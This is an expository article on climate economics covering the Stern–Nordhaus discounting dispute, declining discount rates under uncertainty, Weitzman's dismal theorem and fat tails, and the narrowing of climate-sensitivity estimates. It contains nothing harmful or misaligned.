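According to the Wikipedia article *Stern Review*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta accepted a time preference of 0.1 percent but rejected an elasticity of 1, because the two together would require people to save 97.5 percent of their income.

His figure follows from the Ramsey rule if capital always earns 4 percent, population is constant, and technology never improves. If people save a share s of their income, consumption grows at s × 4 percent a year. The Ramsey rule sets the return, in percent, equal to 0.1 + η × growth. With an η of 1, consumption should therefore grow by 3.9 percent a year, which requires a saving rate of 3.9/4, or 97.5 percent. With an η of 3, the saving rate falls to 32.5 percent.

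The example is less damaging than it looks, because it describes an economy in which saving is the only source of growth and returns to capital never fall. In a growth model like the one in DICE, where capital has an exponent of 0.3 and rising productivity drives growth, the optimal long-run saving rate under Stern's parameters is 28 to 30 percent. That is higher than the 20 percent his team assumed in PAGE, but not absurdly high. Dasgupta's wider point still holds, since an elasticity of 1 implies that today's poor should make fairly large sacrifices for much richer descendants.

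Weitzman (2007) took a position between the two sides in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. He was skeptical of the low discount rate and preferred about 6 percent, at which $100 in a century is worth 30 cents today. He also argued that economists know much less about the right rate than they usually admit, and that averaging over the possible rates favors the lower ones. He thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. To him, the better argument was that society should insure itself against a small chance of enormous losses. Stern's team had made that argument mostly in words, and Weitzman later turned it into a theorem about fat tails.

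Richard Tol and Gary Yohe objected to how the Review presented its results. In *A Review of the Stern Review* (2006), they pointed out that damage of 5 to 20 percent and costs of 1 percent imply benefits of 5 to 20 times the costs, while the full set of numbers in the Review allows ratios from 0.09 to infinity. They warned that alarmism would let opponents of climate policy talk about estimation errors instead of the risks. They agreed that economic arguments justified starting to act immediately, but disputed the certainty of the Review's conclusions and how fast it proposed cutting emissions.

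### The replies

Dietz, Hope, Stern and colleagues (2007) replied in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* that the case for action rested first on a detailed account of physical effects, such as effects on water supply, food, sea level and extreme weather. They asked readers to consider whether avoiding most of these risks was worth 1 percent of output. They called the aggregate modeling "supplementary", said that economists should treat such models with great caution, and noted that only one chapter of the Review dealt with them.

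This defense describes the Review's contents fairly, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Showing that benefits exceed costs requires measuring both in the same unit, and the figure for benefits came from the model. Whether 1 percent is worth paying also depends on how much weight to give harm in the distant future, and Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about that weight.

The team also defended its numbers in a postscript and technical annex, where they varied time preference, the elasticity and the shape of the damage function. They concluded that the wider set of runs would lower the bottom of the 5–20 percent range slightly and raise the top. The exception was a high rate of time preference combined with damage that excluded health and the environment, a combination they considered ethically implausible and too narrow.

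In the runs by Dietz, Hope and Patmore that include damage to health and the environment, raising time preference from 0.1 to 1.5 percent lowers the estimated cost of climate change from 11.1 to 3.3 percent in the main scenario, and from 14.7 to 4.2 percent in the warmer one. All four estimates are above the 1 percent cost of cutting emissions, but the comparison is rough because that cost is a share of annual output, while the estimates are balanced growth equivalents. Even so, a cost of 3.3 percent supports much less urgency than one of 11.1 percent.

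### What produced the gap

Dietz, Hope and Patmore argued that the treatment of risk mattered about as much as discounting. To test this, they kept Stern's parameters and calculated the cost of climate change in four ways, from a single best-guess run to full expected utility. They expressed each result as a permanent percentage loss of consumption, starting now.

| Method | Main scenario | Warmer scenario |
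|---|---|---|
| One run, every input at its most likely value | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| One run, every input at its mean | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Random runs, utility of average consumption | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| Random runs, average utility | 11.1 | 14.7 |

In the main scenario, the cost rises by 7.6 points from the first row to the last, almost as much as the 7.8-point difference in cost between the two rates of time preference. More than half of the rise comes from replacing most likely values with means, which a modeler can do without random draws. Sampling adds 2.4 points because damage curves bend upward. Risk aversion, the step from average consumption to average utility, adds only 0.7 points.

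The contribution of risk therefore depends on whether Nordhaus's best guesses are means or most likely values. Because many inputs in PAGE are skewed, a modeler who enters the most likely values gets about a third of the expected-utility result, while one who enters means gets more than two-thirds. Nordhaus's best guess for climate sensitivity was about 3 °C, which matches the mean in PAGE2002 rather than its most likely value of 2.5 °C. On that input, at least, his method was closer to using means than to using most likely values.

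To test the effect of discounting, Nordhaus put Stern's time preference and elasticity into the 2007 version of DICE. The optimal carbon price for 2015 rose from $35 to $360 per tonne of carbon, or from about $10 to $98 per tonne of CO2. He then kept Stern's time preference but raised the elasticity until the model's returns again matched market returns, and the price fell almost to its original level. This run is the best evidence that Stern's result required a low elasticity as well as near-zero time preference.

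The $360 is higher than the Review's own estimate of $312 per tonne of carbon, even though DICE ran without random draws. The two figures refer to different years and policies, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that discounting can account for nearly the whole gap between the two authors' carbon prices. Random draws still raise the cost substantially in PAGE, but a best-guess run of DICE happens to imply about as much damage as an average over PAGE runs.

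Hope's comparison of his PAGE2002 result with Stern's supports the same conclusion, since both results were averages over random runs and time preference accounted for the largest difference between them. Stern's estimate was also high compared with earlier estimates. Tol's 2005 survey, which Dietz, Hope and Patmore cite, found a mean of $122 per tonne of carbon across all studies and $43 across peer-reviewed ones.

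Damage assumptions explain less of the gap than Stern's critics suggested. When Dietz, Hope and Patmore fixed the damage exponent in PAGE at 2, as in DICE, the cost of climate change was 10.4 percent, close to the 11.1 percent from Stern's range of exponents. The damage in this century was not unusually high either. The DICE-2023 formula gives a loss of 5.3 percent of output at 3.9 °C, twice the mean loss in PAGE in 2100.

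The damage function is still an important assumption. In the same runs, setting its exponent to 1 lowered the cost to 5.4 percent, and setting it to 3 raised the cost to 33.3 percent. The size of an abrupt loss had a smaller but still large effect. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent of output increased the cost from 7.9 to 12.9 percent. Dietz, Hope and Patmore called the formula for abrupt losses "a genuine guesstimate".

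### Why the parts do not add up

The gap cannot be divided neatly between discounting and risk, because their effects compound. In the warmer scenario, with every input at its most likely value and time preference of 1.5 percent, the cost is 1.4 percent. Lowering time preference to 0.1 percent adds 3.2 points, and switching to expected utility instead adds 2.8 points. Making both changes adds 13.3 points, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

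Lower time preference raises the cost by a factor of 3.3, expected utility raises it by a factor of 3.0, and the two together raise it by a factor of 10.5, so the effects roughly multiply. The worst outcomes in PAGE arrive mainly after 2100, so including them greatly changes the total only if the discount rate is low enough to give those years some weight. In these runs, discounting and the treatment of risk contribute about equally to the increase, but only because the comparison starts from most likely values and keeps the elasticity at 1.

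The effects of changing the elasticity, η, can't be cleanly separated. Beckerman and Hepburn pointed out that η measures both aversion to inequality and aversion to risk. A higher η raises the discount rate when people are growing richer, so future damage counts for less. It also implies greater aversion to very bad outcomes, so uncertain damage counts for more.

The second effect is easy to see in a single year. Suppose climate change will destroy either 10 or 50 percent of that year's consumption, with equal probability, so the average loss is 30 percent. The gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 33 percent if η is 1, and 38 percent if η is 3.

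In the main scenario, the discounting effect dominates. With a time preference of 0.1 percent, raising η from 1 to 3 cuts the cost from 11.1 to 1.3 percent, much as one would expect from Dasgupta's criticism. In the warmer scenario, the cost falls from 14.7 percent to 7.4 percent at an η of 2, then rises to 13.2 percent at an η of 3. Nearly all of that 13.2 percent comes from risk aversion. When the calculation leaves out risk aversion by using the utility of average consumption, the cost at an η of 3 is only 1.3 percent.

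The rebound depends on fewer than 5 percent of the 1,000 runs, because the mean cost at an η of 3 lies above the 95th percentile. Dietz, Hope and Patmore also limited losses to 99 percent of world output, since a damage function can otherwise produce losses greater than total output. They report that only one or two runs in the warmer scenario reached this limit. But with an η of 3, a dollar is worth a million times as much to someone who has lost 99 percent of their consumption as to someone who has lost nothing. One such run can change the average considerably, so the 13.2 percent estimate is far less reliable than the 11.1 percent estimate in the main scenario.

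A steeper damage function makes the reversal stronger. With an η of 3 in the main scenario, raising the damage exponent from 2 to 3 increases the cost from 1.1 percent to 51.9 percent. Even at a time preference rate of 1.5 percent, an exponent of 3 gives a cost of 13.1 percent, higher than Stern's 11 percent for the same scenario.

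## Discount rates when future growth is uncertain

Stern and Nordhaus argued over which discount rate was right. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) had already shown that if nobody knows the right rate, a government should use one that falls as the horizon lengthens. Economists now derive falling rates either from uncertainty about the interest rate itself or from uncertainty about economic growth.

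### Averaging discount factors

A discount factor is the value today of a dollar at some future date. At a constant rate r, the factor for a dollar in t years is e^(−rt). Suppose the true rate is either 1 or 7 percent, with equal odds. Then $100 in a century is worth either $36.79 or 9 cents today, and the average of those two values is $18.44. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent instead gives $1.83.

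Weitzman argued for the $18.44. A government that pays for a project now cares about the expected value of what it will get back, so it should average discount factors, not rates. The certainty-equivalent rate R(t) is the single rate that gives the same value:

e^(−R(t) × t) = Σ p_j × e^(−r_j × t)

where p_j is the probability of the rate r_j. In the example, R is 3.6 percent at 10 years, 1.7 percent at 100 years and 1.2 percent at 300 years.

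The high rate loses its influence over time because distant payoffs have little present value when discounted at that rate. At a century, the 7 percent case contributes only a quarter of 1 percent of the expected value. R falls slowly because it averages over the whole period from today, but the equivalent rate between year 100 and year 101 is already down to 1.01 percent.

Cropper, Freeman and colleagues stress in *Declining Discount Rates* that the equivalent rate falls over time only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate were redrawn every year as either 1 or 7 percent, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.96 percent. Weitzman thought lasting uncertainty realistic because the return on capital a century from now depends on technologies nobody can yet imagine.

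Uncertainty also removes an old objection to falling discount rates, which is that they lead governments to reverse decisions without learning anything new. Suppose a government in 2000 decides to use a rate of 5 percent for the next hundred years and zero after that. It will give up $1 in 2150 to gain $2 in 2200, since it does not discount between those dates. As the dates come within a hundred years, the 5 percent rate will apply to them, and the government will want to reverse its decision. If the rate falls only because the true rate is unknown, a government will change its mind only if it learns more about the rate.

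### Two centuries of interest rates

How fast the equivalent rate falls depends on how long interest rates stay above or below their average. Newell and Pizer's *Discounting the distant future* (2003) uses yields on long-term United States government bonds from 1798 to 1999 to estimate that about 98 percent of any deviation carries over into the next year.

The estimate is so close to 100 percent that the data cannot rule out that value. At 100 percent, interest rates follow a random walk, in which every shock is permanent, while at any lower value they eventually return to a long-run mean. Newell and Pizer simulated 100,000 future paths for each case, starting from an interest rate of 4 percent, and averaged the discount factors. The table shows the value today of $100 received in the future, with interest compounded annually.

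| Years ahead | Constant 4% | Return to the mean | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.98 | $2.61 | $5.09 |
| 200 | $0.04 | $0.10 | $1.54 |
| 300 | less than $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.89 |

If rates follow a random walk, the equivalent rate between neighboring years falls to 2 percent after a century and 1 percent after two. If rates return to a mean, the equivalent rate stays above 3 percent for 200 years. The present value of the damage from a tonne of emissions nearly doubles with a random walk but rises by only 14 percent with mean reversion.

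Standard statistical tests are inconclusive between a random walk and a model in which rates return to their mean. Newell and Pizer preferred the random walk because it would have predicted past rates better. A mean-reverting forecast made in 1899 would have had a 95 percent range entirely above the actual rates after the late 1930s. That error is serious because the lowest rates determine the result.

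### Economists' opinions as data

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, took his probabilities from the opinions of 2,160 economists. He asked them what real interest rate to use for projects against climate change, and their answers ran from −3 to 27 percent, with a mean of about 4 percent. The distribution looked like a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. Averaging the discount factors over such a curve gives

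R(t) = (a / t) × ln(1 + t / b)

where a and b set the curve's shape and scale. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, fitted a at 2.54 and b at 63.08, which gives 4.0 percent at one year, 2.4 percent at 100 years and 1.3 percent at 400. They used only the positive answers. That restriction matters, because a single answer of −3 percent among 2,160 would by itself make a dollar 256 years from now worth more than a dollar today.

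*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the decline in the discount rate over longer horizons as a shift in influence among economists. In the short run, every economist's opinion counts equally. Those who favor a high rate place almost no weight on the distant future, so the opinions of those who favor a low rate end up determining its value.

Freeman and Groom objected that this makes sense only if the answers are ethical views, because asking more people does not resolve an ethical disagreement. If the economists were instead forecasting future interest rates, each answer was a noisy estimate of one true number, and averaging thousands of them removes most of the noise. With 2,160 independent forecasts, the rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point over 400 years.

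Forecasters share information and make similar mistakes, so Freeman and Groom also tried treating the survey as equivalent to only 12 independent forecasts. The 400-year rate was then 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under gamma discounting, and the SCC was a third of its value under gamma discounting. Weitzman's question asked for an "interest rate" but mentioned climate change, so either reading is possible.

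Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about each component of the discount rate separately. In 2014 they contacted 627 researchers who had published papers related to discounting, and 185 gave numerical answers.

| Long-run, worldwide value | Mean | Median | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference, % | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
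| Elasticity of marginal utility | 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth of consumption per person, % | 1.70 | 1.60 | 2 |
| Riskless interest rate, % | 2.38 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommended discount rate, % | 2.27 | 2 | 2 |

The recommended rates are well below those in Weitzman's survey, which had a median of 3 percent. The experts also agree more than the Stern dispute would suggest. More than three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Stern's 1.4 percent falls within that range, while Nordhaus's rate is well above it.

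Most of the experts did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. The rule gives 3.4 percent when applied to their mean answers, more than a percentage point above the mean rate they recommended. Experts who mentioned uncertainty in their comments recommended rates 0.69 percentage points lower than the others did, the direction the theory predicts. On average, the experts thought governments should give ethics 62 percent of the weight and market returns 38 percent. In a follow-up comparison with philosophers, Nesje found areas of broad agreement, though philosophers more often wanted a different ethical framework altogether.

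### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that one could just as well calculate what today's cost would grow to by the future date. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $1,097 at 7 percent. The average is $550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. As the horizon lengthens, this rate rises toward 7 percent, the highest possible rate, while Weitzman's falls toward 1 percent, the lowest.

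Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, settled the matter together. The conflict disappears once people adapt their consumption to the true rate and, as Gollier and Weitzman put it in the working paper, probabilities are "adjusted for risk". People who plan well are indifferent between spending one more dollar now and investing it for t years, so

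u′(c_0) = e^((r − ρ)t) × u′(c_t)

where u′ is the value of an extra dollar, c_0 and c_t are consumption now and in t years, and ρ is the pure rate of time preference.

Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, and consumption starts at the same level in both worlds. After a century, people in the 7 percent world are 403 times as rich as those in the 1 percent world, so a dollar does them 1/403 as much good. Gollier's average of $550 gives a dollar the same weight in both worlds. If the invested sums are instead weighted by how much good a dollar does in each world, their average implies a rate of 1.7 percent, the same as Weitzman's method.

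Other assumptions can make the rate even lower. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, used a growth model in which bad news about the return on capital makes people cut their consumption at once, in proportion to the return. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 3, a world with a 1 percent return gets 343 times the weight of one with a 7 percent return, and the equivalent rate starts barely above 1 percent. Weitzman called the model "a kind of fable or parable", but it shows how much the rate depends on what else goes wrong when returns are low. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, showed that no preferences within the standard discounted-utility framework support the simple gamma formula in general. Weitzman's figure of 1.7 percent is therefore correct only for some economies, such as the logarithmic one above.

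### Precaution when growth is uncertain

The Ramsey rule, which sets the discount rate at ρ + ηg, already accounts for a dollar being worth less to richer people than to poorer ones. Under some kinds of uncertainty about the growth rate g, it gives a discount rate that falls with the time horizon.

Let X be the growth in the logarithm of consumption over t years. With the utility function in DICE, a sure dollar in t years is worth e^(−ρt) times the average of e^(−ηX). If X follows a bell curve with mean μt and variance V, that average is e^(−ημt + η²V/2), so the certainty-equivalent rate is

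R(t) = ρ + ημ − ½ η² V / t

The last part is the precautionary term. Bad luck raises the value of an extra dollar by more than equally good luck lowers it, so uncertainty about the future is a reason to save more for it.

If yearly growth shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, V is σ²t and the deduction is ½η²σ² at every horizon. With an elasticity of 2 and a volatility of 2 percent, the deduction is 0.08 percentage points. But if the average growth rate is also unknown, any error in estimating it recurs every year. A standard deviation of s in the average adds s²t² to V and ½η²s²t to the deduction. With the same elasticity and an s of 1 percentage point, this adds 2 percentage points to the deduction at 100 years.

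The rate cannot keep falling in a straight line for long. At 300 years the deduction reaches 6 points, which would make the rate negative. This happens because a bell curve for average growth allows a small chance that consumption will shrink for centuries. If average growth is instead equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent, its standard deviation is still 1 point, but the rate has a floor. The table gives R in percent for ρ = 0, η = 2, mean growth of 2 percent and volatility of 2 percent.

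| What is uncertain | 10 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shocks only | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Also average growth, on a bell curve | 3.7 | 1.9 | −2.1 |
| Also average growth, either 1% or 3% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Shocks to growth that partly carry over from one year to the next also produce a declining discount rate. According to Cropper and colleagues, estimates from past American consumption imply that about 30 percent of a shock carries over, which makes the decline very gradual. A fast decline therefore requires uncertainty about the long-run average growth rate, and this uncertainty is hard to measure from historical data.

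### The climate beta

All these calculations value a benefit that is certain, or at least unrelated to how rich people turn out to be. Weitzman stated this assumption in 1998, but it may not hold for climate policy. The climate beta is the percentage by which the benefit of cutting emissions rises when consumption is 1 percent higher. If beta is positive, the policy pays off most when people are rich and need the money least, so its expected benefits deserve a higher discount rate. With the same bell curve as before, the rate becomes

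R(t) = ρ + ημ − ½ η² V / t + beta × η V / t

The precautionary term and the risk premium both grow with V, and they cancel when beta is half of η. If η is 2, a beta of 1 keeps the discount rate from declining with the horizon, and a higher beta makes it rise.

Growth pushes up the climate beta. In DICE, warming destroys a share of output, so a world with twice the output loses twice as much at the same temperature. Faster growth also brings more emissions. In an extreme case, Ye and colleagues assumed that AI would transform growth as the Industrial Revolution did. With weak climate policy, the social cost of carbon in 2100 was $4,107 per tonne of CO2, against $492 without AI.

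Uncertainty about the climate, by contrast, lowers beta. If warming turns out to be unusually harmful, people will be poorer and each avoided tonne of emissions will be worth more. Cutting emissions then works like insurance, which justifies a lower discount rate. The sign of beta therefore depends on whether growth or climate damage is the larger source of uncertainty. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that emission cuts share half of the economy's risk, which means a beta of 0.5. The experts whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed favored a riskless rate of 2 percent, but they were not asked what premium to add for climate projects.

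A higher discount rate does not always mean a lower SCC, because uncertain growth also raises the expected damage when beta is positive. In the bell-curve example with unknown average growth, uncertainty multiplies the present value of damage a century ahead by 8 if beta is 0 and by 1.7 if beta is 1.

*Climate Policy and Growth Uncertainty* (Jensen and Traeger, 2012) adds growth shocks to the 2007 version of DICE, with a planner who takes them into account. The shocks changed the SCC by up to 23 percent, raising or lowering it depending on how strongly the planner preferred smooth consumption over time. Cai reports a similar reversal in later models with long-lasting growth shocks, where greater risk aversion lowers the SCC if people are quite willing to shift consumption between periods and raises it if they are not.

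### Governments that use falling rates

The British Treasury adopted a falling schedule of discount rates in 2003. It starts at 3.5 percent, which is a time preference of 1.5 percent plus an elasticity of 1 times growth of 2 percent. The certainty-equivalent rate falls to 2 percent at 300 years. The Treasury took the speed of the decline from Newell and Pizer's random-walk model, which was estimated from American bond yields.

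France followed in 2005 with a rate of 4 percent for the first 30 years and 2 percent for later years. The French experts described their schedule as broadly consistent with a one-third chance that growth will average 0.5 percent and a two-thirds chance that it will average 2 percent. By 2014, Norway and Denmark had also adopted falling rates, and the Netherlands and Sweden were considering them. The United States was still using constant rates of 3 and 7 percent.

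In 2016 Gollier still listed Britain, France and Norway as users of the method. Governments revise these schedules, so the list may have changed by 2026. By 2014, British officials had used their schedule to evaluate the High Speed 2 rail line, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority was using it to budget for work on old nuclear sites.

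## Extreme warming and the narrowing of climate sensitivity

A discount rate that falls over time gives more weight to the centuries when the planet will still be warming from today's emissions. How warm it eventually gets depends heavily on climate sensitivity. In 2007 the IPCC's best estimate was 3 °C, but scientists could not rule out 6 °C or even 10 °C. Weitzman argued that these unlikely values could matter more to a cost-benefit analysis than the discount rate.

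### Why the upper tail was so long

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, traced the long tail to the arithmetic of feedbacks. Without feedbacks, doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warming adds water vapor to the air and melts reflective ice, and both cause more warming. If each degree leads to a further f degrees, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which comes to

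ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models. The best estimate of warming is then 3.4 °C. If f is two standard deviations lower, warming is 2.0 °C, and if f is two standard deviations higher, warming is 13 °C. A symmetric error in f produces a lopsided error in warming because the denominator, 1 − f, gets very small as f approaches 1.

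Better knowledge of the feedbacks only partly reduces the chance of warming above 4.5 °C. If the standard deviation of f falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of more than 8 °C falls from 16 to 2 percent, but the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C stays at 18 percent, because that interval gains as much probability from higher values as it loses to lower ones. Roe and Baker therefore expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range as the last.

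### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) starts from 22 studies of climate sensitivity cited by the IPCC. On average, they gave a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C, and Weitzman read them as implying about a 1 percent chance of more than 10 °C. He then added feedbacks that the studies left out, such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost. An estimate based on ice cores put their contribution to f at 0.067. In Roe and Baker's formula, adding this amount raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. Weitzman settled on a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, and called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

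His theorem doesn't depend on those numbers. Let consumption today be 1, and let X be the logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage. As in the calculation of the precautionary term in the discount rate, an extra unit of consumption at that time is worth e^(−ηX) times as much as one today, apart from pure time preference. The average of that value over all possible futures determines how much society should give up now for one certain extra unit later.

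If X follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s, that average is finite. But nobody knows s. In Weitzman's model, people have to infer it from n observations and from a prior belief of strength k, which makes large values of s unlikely but never impossible. Averaging over all the bell curves that remain possible gives a Student t distribution. Far out in its tail, the probability density shrinks only as a power of the distance:

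density ∝ |X|^−(n+k)

As losses grow, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite for any η above zero. More observations make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the average finite. Discounting doesn't help either, because any positive fraction of an infinite value is still infinite.

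The table shows this for an η of 2 and an n + k of 10. Each row doubles the loss on the logarithmic scale, which divides the density by about 1,000.

| Consumption left, as a share of today's | Value of an extra unit | Relative density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1/1 million | 100 |
| 1/100 million | 10 million billion | 1/1 billion | 10 million |

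The product falls at first and rises steeply only at consumption levels that nobody could survive, so an analyst who stopped at the second row might think the tail was harmless. In the third row, someone who lives on $6,000 a year would be left with 60 cents a year.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions. He made the average finite by assuming a floor D, a level of consumption below which people die. To set the floor, he used the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people are willing to pay for small cuts in the risk of death, per death avoided. If λ is that value divided by a person's consumption, and death has a utility of zero, then

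D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

Studies of individuals suggest a λ of very roughly 100. With an η of 2, the floor is then about 1 percent of today's consumption, so an extra unit of consumption is never worth more than about 10,000 times its value today. The last two rows of the table would add almost nothing.

The difficulty is that λ now has to stand for the value of civilization, or even of life on Earth, and Weitzman thought that this would be much higher than 100. His utility function, with an η of 2, implies that people should be willing to give up a share w of their consumption to remove a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe, where

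w = pλ / (1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's own example, the probability is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, which makes the share 83 percent. At the same probability, the share would be 33 percent with a λ of 100 and 98 percent with a λ of 10,000. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer now depends on λ, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### The replies

Nordhaus objected first to the assumption that losses have no limit. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), a discussion draft, he imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If Weitzman's utility function has no floor, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so he proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

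Pindyck made a similar argument in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. If the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, its average is finite even under a fat-tailed distribution. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the limit, the degree of risk aversion and the damage function. This is presumably because moderately large losses, which may be more common under the thin-tailed distribution, count for more than the most extreme ones.

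Weitzman anticipated this reply. He agreed that an analyst can always remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the distribution, but pointed out that the result then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. The formula for w supports him when λ is unknown. The objection is stronger if people can agree on a rough value for λ, because the theorem then becomes an ordinary, if very sensitive, calculation.

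Nordhaus also tried to limit the uncertainty about the climate itself. Ice cores show that temperature and CO2 rose and fell together over the last 400,000 years. Part of this correlation exists because warming raises CO2, so a simple regression overstates how strongly CO2 warms the planet, and its result can serve as an upper bound. Nordhaus put the bound at about 12 °C. However, a limit on warming does not limit the loss of welfare, because nobody knows how much damage even 10 °C would do.

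His other test used data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He looked at the worst ten-year declines. Output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of cases, and the tail followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 2 to 4.5. He calculated that, with an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

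This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus fitted a power law to consumption itself. Weitzman's model instead applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme losses far more likely. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart in a sample where the worst cases are countries like Liberia during its civil war. Those countries could also trade with a functioning world economy, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

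Nordhaus's point about policy is harder to answer. The theorem measures how bad the future might be but does not include policy. If emission cuts could not prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would be equally bad with or without the cuts and would not affect the comparison between the two. The tail justifies large spending on cuts only if the cuts would make it thinner.

Another worry is that the theorem applies to too many things. Weitzman listed about half a dozen other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems". He answered that people know more about some of these risks than about others. Astronomers have data on orbits and past impacts, and he estimated that a huge asteroid strike in the next two centuries is about 10,000 times less likely than the climate disaster to which he gave a 1 percent chance. On genetically modified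 crops, he argued that natural selection has already tried countless mutations. Humanity has no comparable experience of adding this much CO2 to the air this fast. He admitted that the ranking was "little more than raw intuition".

Nordhaus (2009) concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem contains an important point about the choice of distributions but holds only under limited conditions. By 2011 he and Weitzman did not disagree so sharply. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details, and Nordhaus's draft had also called for careful attention to tail events.

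### A fat tail in DICE

Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, tested what a fat tail does in a full model. They used the 2007 version of DICE, in which the share of output lost to warming is

d = aT^N / (1 + aT^N)

with a at 0.002838 and N normally at 2. They drew climate sensitivity from a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. They fitted it to the IPCC's range and Weitzman's guesses, so it had a median of about 3 °C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 10 °C. For N, they used a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 5. They also removed the model's limit on warming and its floor under the capital stock, either of which could hide a catastrophe.

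The average result barely changed as the number of runs grew. If expected losses were infinite, it should have kept getting worse, because larger samples contain more extreme draws. The lowest consumption per person reached in any year, averaged over the runs, was $6,590 with 1,000 draws and $6,610 with 500,000, compared with $6,620 in standard DICE. The optimal policy took 180 years to eliminate emissions, compared with 200 in standard DICE.

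The averages hide a small region with terrible results. With an N of 2 or 3, consumption never fell below its starting level, even at a sensitivity of 10 °C. With an N of 4, it began to fall below that level partway between 3 and 10 °C, and with an N of 5 it fell below it throughout that range. The shape of the damage curve explains these differences. Warming destroys half of output at 19 °C when N is 2, at about 7 °C when N is 3, and at a little over 4 °C when N is 4.

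Disaster therefore requires both a high sensitivity and a steep damage curve. In these distributions, sensitivity has a 9 percent chance of exceeding 6 °C and N has an 8 percent chance of exceeding 4, so both occur in only about 0.7 percent of draws. Ackerman and colleagues described their distribution for N as "arbitrary" and "fact-free", so the averages are no more reliable than that choice. The runs are more useful for showing which combinations of sensitivity and N produce a catastrophe in DICE.

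Policy responded more than consumption did. At an N of 2, raising the sensitivity from 3 to 10 °C cut the time to eliminate emissions from two centuries to a little over one. At an N of 4 or 5, eliminating them took a century or less at 3 °C and 30 years or less at 10 °C.

### How the range narrowed

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC kept that range in its first three reports, then raised the lower end in 2007. *Call Off the Quest* (2007), a commentary in *Science*, pointed out that the new range still left a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it. In 2013 the IPCC reversed that change, so Roe and Baker's forecast for that report was about right.

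The change came with a 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, which combined evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and climates of the distant past. The IPCC drew on their work in 2021.

| Assessment | Range, °C | Best estimate, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
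| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9 | 3.1 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

Combining independent evidence shrinks the tail quickly. If each of three independent lines of evidence makes 6 °C a tenth as likely as 3 °C, together they make it a thousandth as likely. Nordhaus criticized Weitzman on these grounds in 2010, because Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of his 22 studies. Averaging is correct only if every study uses the same data. If the studies are at least partly independent, their combined tail is thinner than the average of their separate tails.

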